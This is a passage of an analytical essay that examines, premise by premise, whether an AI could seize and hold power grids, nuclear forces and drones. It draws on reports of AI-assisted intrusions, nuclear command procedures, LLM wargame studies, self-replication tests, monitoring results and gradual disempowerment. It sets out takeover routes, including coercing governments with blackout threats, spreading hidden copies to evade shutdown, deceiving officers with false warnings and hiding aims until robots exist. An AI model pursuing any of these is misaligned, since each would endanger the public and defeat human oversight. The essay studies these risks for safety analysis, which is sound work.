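The attack used familiar methods, but Claude added speed and some knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker seemed to lack. Dragos says Claude recognised the connection to the plant within hours of getting access to the office network, and that AI cut the work on attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attacks took specialists months or years to prepare, so an AI that supplied the specialist knowledge could make similar attacks much more common. But recognising a path into a plant is only a small part of that preparation.

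Dragos also says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The company sells the kind of industrial monitoring it recommends, so its advice calls for some caution. Its finding that the most alarming claims go beyond the evidence is more persuasive, because greater alarm would probably help its business.

### Old equipment and simultaneous attacks

People who think infrastructure would be easy to seize often point out, fairly, that much of it is old and insecure. GCHQ, the British intelligence and cyber security agency, says in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that many industrial control systems were not designed with security in mind, and that AI will almost certainly increase the number and speed of attacks on systems that haven't received the latest security fixes.

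Old equipment can also be easier to recover. Ukrainian engineers restored power quickly because they could still close breakers by hand. A newer grid with better security but no staff at its substations might be harder to break into but slower to restart. Poor security makes a system easier to enter and disrupt, but an attacker would still need fuel, repairs and cooperation to direct it.

An AI could also attack many utilities at once. The attack in Ukraine hit three companies, while an AI with thousands of copies might try to hit every utility in a country. If each attack had a 30% chance of success, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, and the attacks were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of ten succeeded.

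The cost of repeated attempts probably wouldn't prevent an AI from taking over infrastructure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length attempt on one of its cyber ranges (simulated networks) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000, though an AI that had taken over a data centre might not have to pay for computing at all.

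The attacks wouldn't be independent, though. Copies of a model often have the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. But a flaw in a controller that hundreds of utilities use could let the copies into all of them. Real utilities might also be much harder targets than Cooling Tower, and a few early failed attacks could alert other utilities.

Simultaneous attacks would make recovery much slower. Electricity companies normally lend each other repair crews after a storm, but they couldn't if they all needed their own crews at once. If the attackers also damaged large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, parts of a country might be without power for months. Many people could die in such an outage, even if no AI took control of anything.

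An AI that attacked many systems at once would still have difficulty keeping them. Suppose it gained control of 100 utilities, and each had a 10% chance per day of getting rid of it. After 30 days the AI would control about four. It could try to break in again, but by then the attack would be public knowledge, and some utilities would have disconnected their control computers and gone back to working by hand.

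### Threats instead of control

An AI might win large concessions without running a power grid if it could credibly threaten to shut the grid down or could disrupt it repeatedly. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers more than $4 million, although they never controlled the pipeline.

Whether an AI could win concessions by threatening infrastructure depends on what it demands. A company will often pay a ransom that costs less than another week of disruption, but a government is unlikely to surrender permanently to avoid a blackout that its engineers might end within hours. A demand to leave one data centre running is more worrying. An official might agree to it rather than let people lose their heating in a cold winter, and that would give the AI time to prepare something worse.

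An AI that threatened to attack infrastructure would have to prove that it could cause the damage, perhaps with a short blackout, and this would help defenders find out how it got in. People would also have to believe that the AI would stop if they agreed to its terms. If they expected endless demands, accepting temporary damage might be the better choice.

This version of the argument is more plausible than one in which an AI runs the grid against everybody's wishes. It assumes only that an AI could repeatedly disrupt infrastructure, which is a much weaker claim than that it could command it. But it depends more on premise 6, the AI's power over people, because the AI gains nothing unless somebody gives in.

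### Defenders with the same AI

Utilities can use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. In July 2026 AISI described using several leading models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. One model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The model's work cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

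However, finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it. An office can usually update a computer overnight, but a water company may have to wait until it can safely stop a pump, and some old controllers have no update available. If AI cut the time to find a flaw from a month to an hour but the repair still took six months, attackers with the same AI would have most of those six months to exploit the flaw.

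Defenders also have some advantages. They can test their systems with full knowledge of how those systems work, while an attacker has to discover this without raising an alarm. Defenders also don't have to fix every weakness, since removing one step from a five-step attack may stop it, provided the attacker has no easy way around the missing step.

Defenders may also get the best models first. AISI found in July that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A utility with access to a closed model could use this lead to look for flaws that attackers would soon be able to find with an open one. But a few months leaves little time to fix them if the utility stops its plant for maintenance only once a year.

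One open-weight model has since come closer to the leading models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

The gap between open and closed models matters mainly when the attackers are people. In the takeover argument, the attacker might be the most capable model in existence, perhaps one its developer never released. Utilities would then have a head start only if the developer had already given them access to that model, and they would have to trust copies of the attacker to guard them. Manually operated breakers avoid that problem, but they help only if the utility still has enough staff to send out to operate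 them.

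## Taking over nuclear and conventional defence systems

Nuclear forces depend on people even more than a power grid does. Officers check the warnings, a political leader decides, and crews carry out the order. Premise 7 holds only if an AI can reach the channels of control, but some of the channels for a nuclear order rely on printed codes and manual steps. An AI might still cause a launch by deceiving those people, or gain command because a military had given it authority.

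### From warning to launch

The United States has published more about its nuclear procedures than most countries have. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track missiles in flight. Officers compare these signals and judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it might be, they connect the president with military advisers. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, as Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command and control.

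To order a nuclear launch, the president reads out an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends a coded message to the forces. Crews check the message against codes in their own safes. In an underground launch centre, two officers then turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to do the same before a missile will fire.

Hays describes the "always/never rule" behind this procedure, which requires that the weapons always work as the president orders and never work without that order. An intruder could violate the first requirement much more easily than the second. In 2010 an equipment fault cut American launch crews off from 50 missiles for most of an hour, but none of them launched.

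| Step | What an intruder might do over a network | What it couldn't supply that way |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Show false launches or hide real ones | Matching signals from sensors it hadn't entered |
| Assessment | Give officers misleading analysis | The officers' own judgement |
| Decision | Imitate an adviser on a call | The president's order |
| Authentication | Send a message in the right format | Secret codes that exist only on paper |
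| Launch | Block or delay an order | Crews to turn the keys |

To seize the arsenal, an AI would have to supply everything in the last column or find people who would. Stealing valid codes would help a great deal, because crews train to obey a valid order without asking who decided on it. But the codes change, so the AI would need new ones for as long as it wanted to maintain the threat. It would also have to prevent the president from using the same missiles and technicians from disabling them. A single unauthorised launch could kill millions of people without giving the AI control of the arsenal.

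Other countries have different safeguards. British submarine crews, for example, can physically fire their missiles without a code from London. An intruder would have no code to steal, but would still have to get the crew to act.

### Weapons with fewer people in the chain

Conventional weapons can need far fewer people between a command and an attack than nuclear weapons do. Some have selected targets automatically for decades. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) gives the example of Second World War torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. Dozens of countries now protect their warships with guns that can shoot down missiles automatically. An intruder who controlled weapons like these wouldn't have to persuade anyone to fire them.

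Breaking into weapons systems may not be very hard. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons they examined during development. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day.

Keeping control of drones is harder than seizing it, as it is with a power grid. Drones soon need fuel or charged batteries, and people have to reload them. Their owners can jam their radio links or shoot them down. A malicious software update might reach thousands of drones at once, but commanders could ground the rest of the fleet as soon as the first ones began behaving abnormally.

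Maas and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons would soon be able to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They cited the weapons' cost and limited production. Production has grown enormously since then. Ukraine said that it alone made more than two million drones in 2024, although people flew most of them.

I think hijacked drones are a more plausible form of direct seizure than hijacked missiles. They would also be more useful to an AI that wanted to guard a data centre or control a city.

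### Seizure, deception and delegation

An AI could come to direct military force in three main ways. In direct seizure, it breaks into a system and issues commands. In deception, it uses false warnings or corrupted advice to get people with authority to act. In delegation, a military gives it the authority.

Popular versions of the takeover argument usually describe an AI seizing defence systems directly. The phrase "It would take over the defence systems" suggests an intruder, as does Sullivan's War College essay, in which a commercial AI gets past every barrier.

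The films that made this idea famous are partly about people delegating control to machines. In the *Terminator* series, the US military puts Skynet in charge of its strategic forces. In *WarGames*, the military replaces launch officers with a computer after too many of them refuse to turn their keys in a drill. Hays reports that Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* and asked his advisers how secure the real system was.

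Much specialist writing concerns deception and delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could together produce a war without an AI deciding to start one. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, thinks AI could prevent some human errors in a crisis, but warns that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

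Accidents like these don't depend on premise 5, because they can happen even if the AI has no goals. Other dangers come from what states do with AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could help one country find another's submarines and missiles, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. The countries under threat might then operate their own forces in more dangerous ways. This creates a serious risk of nuclear war without an AI taking control.

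### False alarms

The deception route has some precedent in past false warnings, although those so far came from faults and mistakes. In November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few.

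An AI trying to start a war with a false warning would have to get past both technical and human checks. It would need to corrupt several independent sensors, or the system that combines their data, and make the fake attack seem plausible to experienced officers. The officers would be easier to convince during a crisis, when they already expected an attack.

Better AI could also make false alarms rarer but accidental war more likely, if leaders trusted its warnings more. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years, and leaders would act on 1% of them. That would cause an average of one accidental war every 1,000 years. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, but leaders trusted it enough to act on 20% of them, there would be one every 500 years. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones.

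How much protection a human "in the loop" provides depends on whether people keep checking the evidence for themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that the phrase has historically meant that people verified information from warning systems and dealt with technical problems, as well as making the launch decision. If AI did most of the verification and troubleshooting, the president would still decide, but fewer people would be able to say that the warning was wrong.

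### Delegation to machines

The Soviet Union came fairly close to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, was supposed to detect nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. It would then let officers in a protected bunker order a launch, so the last step was still left to people. Russian officers have said the system still exists.

American plans give AI a supporting role. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, told senators that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. According to Hays, the new nuclear command system must also fit with a wider programme to link sensors and forces across the US military. Such links could provide better information, but they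 could also create more ways for errors and intruders to enter the system.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that by July 2026 militaries were rapidly bringing AI into all aspects of their operations, potentially including nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats military decision support as a high-risk use that needs independent review, records that auditors can inspect, and tests of how people work with the system. Wider use doesn't necessarily give AI more authority. For example, a program that predicts when a lorry will break down counts as military AI but has no control over weapons.

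Maas and colleagues expected most early uses to be in areas such as logistics and maintenance, and expected awkward procurement rules and embarrassing failures to slow adoption. But armed forces have reasons to go further, including speed and a shortage of recruits. Carchidi's article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions a 2023 Japanese plan to replace attack and observation helicopters with uncrewed aircraft, which would need 1,000 fewer personnel. That year General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, predicted that about a third of the most advanced militaries would be robotic within 10 to 15 years.

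A military can also delegate a decision to AI in practice while a person still approves it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied that it let AI identify targets this way and said analysts had to check them independently.

Delegation would save an AI with dangerous aims most of the work that premise 7 requires, because its owners would give it access. But the AI would have to seem reliable for years, including in tests that its owners designed to catch it misbehaving. The unauthorised behaviour of AI agents in 2026 gives militaries a good reason to wait, although an army that thinks its rival is about to automate may not wait.

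### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their statement wasn't a treaty and had no means of enforcement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, cites it as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch.

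Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind. These commitments differ in which steps people have to control.

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
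| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, with AI not to weaken other nuclear safeguards |
| China, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility", and all relevant weapons systems |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Russia, report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | The "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

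The words "informing" and "carrying out" matter because a promise about the decision alone would let AI interpret every warning and write every option before a president chose one. The American commitment of May 2026 is broader, and it means the Trump administration has kept the policy it inherited. But requiring a person to be involved in informing a decision doesn't settle how much checking that person has to do.

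The United Nations General Assembly has also passed a non-binding resolution, 79/239, on military AI in general. In its response, Pakistan supported human control over nuclear use and urged all nuclear states to endorse it. Russia called human control of AI weapons an important constraint, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them.

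As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear states on how to enforce human control. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the association supports promises to keep the decision with a human but calls them "woefully insufficient". These promises mostly address the risk of delegating the decision to AI, and do little to stop a person or an AI system from deceiving the human who makes it.

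### Language models in simulated crises

Several groups have tested what language models do when they play leaders or advisers in a crisis. In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The models are now long out of date.

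*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, and the two didn't have to match. Actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

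Payne reports that 95% of the games reached tactical (battlefield) nuclear use and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats only 25% of the time. Three games ended in full nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule turned into full nuclear war.

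The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne puts all actions on one scale, where threatening a strategic strike ranks above using tactical weapons, so a model that only made the threat would seem to count as having passed the level for tactical use. In one game, Claude chose such a threat because it stopped short of nuclear use.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear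 threats in 8% to 22%.

The answers were also unstable. All five agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some differences may reflect the countries' real policies.

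In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each made the last move in a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, the English rate rose to 93%.

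All three experiments in 2026 included GPT-5.2, so it is possible to compare how the same model behaved in each.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a real country on one decision | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leading an invented country for up to 40 turns | Passed the level for tactical use in 17% of games |
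| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but with a fixed end to the game | Passed that level in every game |
| Touchent, in English | One last move, with no possible retaliation | Launched in every run |

The differences between the experiments are much larger than most of the differences between models within them, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI would recommend nuclear war. None of the three experiments put people through the same scenarios, so they don't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. An earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China did include national security experts, and showed that models could be more aggressive than the experts.

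These experiments provide little evidence about direct seizure, because every model acted on behalf of its assigned country. They are more relevant to delegation, because a model that gives different answers to the same question would be a poor adviser in a nuclear crisis, regardless of how aggressive it is on average.

### Can outsiders check?

Sceptics doubt that leaders would ever give an AI this much influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine's advice when they disagree with it. On this view, Biden and Xi found their promise easy to make because neither would have considered doing otherwise.

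This is a good argument against delegating the final decision. It is weaker against deception, because even a very confident leader has to rely on other people and machines to find out whether missiles are coming, as Petrov's superiors did.

Some earlier sceptics doubted AI's ability. In a 2018 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn described three groups of experts. "Complacents" thought AI would never be good enough to handle the problems of nuclear war, so it would make little difference. "Alarmists" thought AI must never have a part in nuclear decisions because nobody could predict how it would develop. "Subversionists" thought the main danger was that an adversary would trick the AI, for example by feeding it false data. The complacents' position looks much weaker after eight years of progress. The subversionists' worry seems more plausible, since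 a more capable AI could be both more attractive as an adviser and more useful for deceiving an AI adviser.

Sceptics about direct seizure usually point out that nuclear systems are isolated from the internet. The systems' age has also helped protect them. Part of the American system, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. But Hays warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital systems creates new weaknesses, including in supply chains. Isolation also doesn't provide complete protection, since Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuge controls even though they had no internet connection.

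People who take the possibility of seizure seriously also reply that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how isolated these systems are. This is true, and it should make anyone cautious about calling a takeover impossible. But secrecy isn't evidence that a route to takeover exists. An argument that an AI *would* take over the missiles needs such a route, and secrecy also prevents its supporters from showing one.

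Governments can reduce this uncertainty by letting independent testers with security clearance attack their own systems. Reassuring a rival is much harder. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), AI could strengthen human control in some nuclear uses, but international limits on AI in this area are unlikely because they would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but software can be changed after they leave, and few governments would let a rival examine the system that protects their nuclear weapons.

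## Holding control once taken, and control that is handed over

Premise 8 of the takeover argument is that an AI that gained command of a power grid or a missile force could keep it, even though the AI would be running on machines that people power, cool and repair. Takeover stories usually end at the moment of victory, without explaining who would replace the cooling pumps a year later. Some researchers think an AI wouldn't need to seize control, because people will hand it over and then find that they can't take it back.

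### A week, a year and a decade

A data centre stops at once if it loses electricity, and if it loses cooling, its chips soon shut down to prevent damage. Backup generators often hold only one to a few days' fuel. Over longer periods, a data centre depends on much of the world's industry.

| Time | What a data centre needs | Who provides it now |
|---|---|---|
| A week | Electricity, cooling and a network connection | Grid operators, power-station staff and drivers who deliver fuel |
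| A year | Spare pumps, fans, drives and power supplies, and grid repairs after storms | Technicians, warehouse staff and line crews |
| A decade | New chips, batteries and transformers | Mines, chemical companies, toolmakers and chip factories in many countries |

A lack of new chips would be the least urgent of these problems. If 9% of an AI's remaining chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, 39% of the original chips would still work after ten years. The AI would be weaker, but it might survive. It couldn't last nearly as long without people to run the grid.

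Robots could do this work, but there are far too few of them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of precision reducers (gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement) limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are made each year now. Output of robots in general doubles about every three years, and at that pace a thirtyfold increase would take almost 15 years, though growth varies widely between types. RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But most existing robots do one narrow job, so a welding robot, for example, couldn't repair a power line even if an AI took control of it.

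### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Dependence on people also matters in RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to.

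They found no plausible way to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The magazine article calls this a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team couldn't determine whether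 extinction was likely but couldn't rule it out.

The third method was deliberate global warming. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Despite its sceptical reputation, the report calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

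The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

Critics replied that an AI would need much less force to take control from humans than to drive them extinct. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. For example, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day. An AI that had won control could make people work for it, and if it wanted them dead, it would not have to kill them quickly.

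This is a good reply, because the takeover argument is about control. An AI that wants to rule doesn't need to aim for human extinction, and it can let people run the power stations, so two of the four requirements no longer apply.

An AI that relies on human workers has to keep them working. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the occupation. The Germans brought in their own crews to move military trains and punished the strike by blocking food shipments, which contributed to a famine. An AI could punish strikers just as cruelly, but without robots it would have no crews of its own. It would need human supporters, as most rulers do, and some of them would have access to its power supply.

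### Factories that build factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, describes AI that first directs human workers and later does without them. It assumes that AI can already do people's mental work. In the first stage, AI watches manual workers through cameras and tells them what to do, which might double each worker's output. Better organisation might then triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Allowing for uncertainty, Davidson and Hadshar put the total gain at about tenfold.

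Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

1. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
2. A humanoid robot that worked day and night with a top worker's skill might do $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

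Davidson and Hadshar's note gives a first doubling time of about a year in most places, though one line in an appendix says "a few years". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates about a year, using data on American industry. The two estimates aren't independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method.

Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on cost trends in other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. The table shows the resulting growth if the first doubling takes a year.

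| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years until robots double in under a week | Growth in robot numbers by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 | 1 billion-fold |

People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. A billion times that number is about 100 trillion, which is roughly the number of robots Davidson and Hadshar think 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. In the slowest case, then, the number of robots would double weekly only when almost no energy was left for more. For comparison, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

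All these figures assume that AI can already move robots as skilfully as people move their own bodies, and that every necessary part gets cheaper at a similar rate. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a single type of machine or factory could hold back everything else, and Epoch AI expects robot output to stay close to its present trend until new factories open. The number of the world's robots last took six years to double. Raw materials could also limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that they would stop it, because industries have usually found substitutes, but historical growth was never this fast. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses natural resource limits alongside the case for weekly doublings.

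The industrial explosion could eventually end an AI's dependence on human workers, and would also feed the chip-production loop. But people would have to start it. An AI that seized power before the robots existed would have to keep a hostile workforce working for years. One that waited would have to hide its aims while people built the robots, and they might replace it with a newer model before they finished.

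### Switching it off

People could respond by cutting power to the AI's data centres, disconnecting networks, and restoring damaged systems from backups. This is fairly easy if they know where the AI is running. It gets much harder once copies have spread because companies can turn off individual servers, but no single switch shuts down every copy, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains.

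The companies are working on faster responses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the agents unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. So people might well notice too late, but this depends on the monitoring, which can be improved.

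Governments have fewer options against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three that the United States might try alone:

- It could explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take 150 explosions, many buildings would shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
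- It could try to shut down the internet, which has many alternative routes and carries services that people need.
- It could release another AI to hunt the first, and might then lose control of both.

Vermeer concluded that none of the global remedies he examined was likely to be reliable. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, and he assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers. The paper is therefore good evidence that there is no easy global remedy, but it doesn't show that an AI dependent on a few hundred large buildings would be hard to stop.

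Coordination may be the bigger difficulty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts advised the president during a simulated crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants wanted to prepare for war if it was China but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they couldn't do both. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and had spread around the world.

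Participants identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure. They also wanted manual backups and a list of what to unplug first. They thought the United States had neither a plan for such a crisis nor the means to carry one out. Because the scenario stipulated that the agents had spread, the exercises can't show that real agents could do so. But the exercises make it look reasonable to assume that governments would be slow and divided.

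Preparation would help. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working unless they have a valid licence. Axios notes that this would require cooperation between the countries that have such chips, and protection against determined tampering. If it worked, people wouldn't have to find every copy of an AI, because the chips running the hidden copies would stop working when their licences expired.

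### Can an AI copy itself and survive?

If an AI hid 1,000 copies of itself and people had a 99% chance of finding each one, about ten would probably survive. But a copy on a disk does nothing until it has suitable chips to run on, and somebody normally has to pay for those.

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to spread: getting money and computing power, copying its own files out of its developer's systems, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. Models could already rent cloud computers and copy files from systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

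Success rates on separate tasks overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. If an escape had four stages and each worked 60% of the time, all four would work in about 13% of attempts. But an AI might get many attempts, and models have improved since 2025. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

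### Control that nobody seizes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently without any AI trying to take it. They think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions need people. A company has to attract workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it.

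Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Parents and employers see less reason to train anyone for work that AI will soon do, so fewer people could take the work back. Wages fall, so people have less influence as customers. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to voters. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

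In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. No single machine has to misbehave for either to happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the work of many systems, so there would be no rogue AI to switch off.

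| Premise of the takeover argument | In gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|
| 1. AI can do AI research | Dropped, but AI must be able to do most other work |
| 2. Improvements compound | Dropped |
| 3. Chips and human work don't stop the loop | Dropped |
| 4. One system gets far ahead | Dropped, since competition between many systems drives the process |
| 5. The system seeks control | Dropped, since each system may do just what its owner asks |
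| 6. Greater ability brings power | Changed, so that institutions give power to whatever performs best |
| 7. It can reach infrastructure and weapons | Changed, so that access comes with the job, as it would if an army delegated command |
| 8. It can hold what it takes | Changed, so that people can't take back what they gave away |

The argument needs some new premises in exchange:

- AI can replace people in nearly all the work that institutions depend on, including physical work.
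- Competition punishes those who keep people in charge more than laws or customers reward them.
- Institutions serve people largely because they need them, and would stop doing so if they didn't.
- People fail to act together while they still have the power to.

Countries that live on oil money provide a partial test of the claim about institutions. Many of their governments depend little on taxes and give citizens little say. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so oil money alone doesn't produce this result. But Norway already had strong institutions and still needed its people's work, including to run the oil industry. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work would weaken people's position much further.

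### Would people let it happen?

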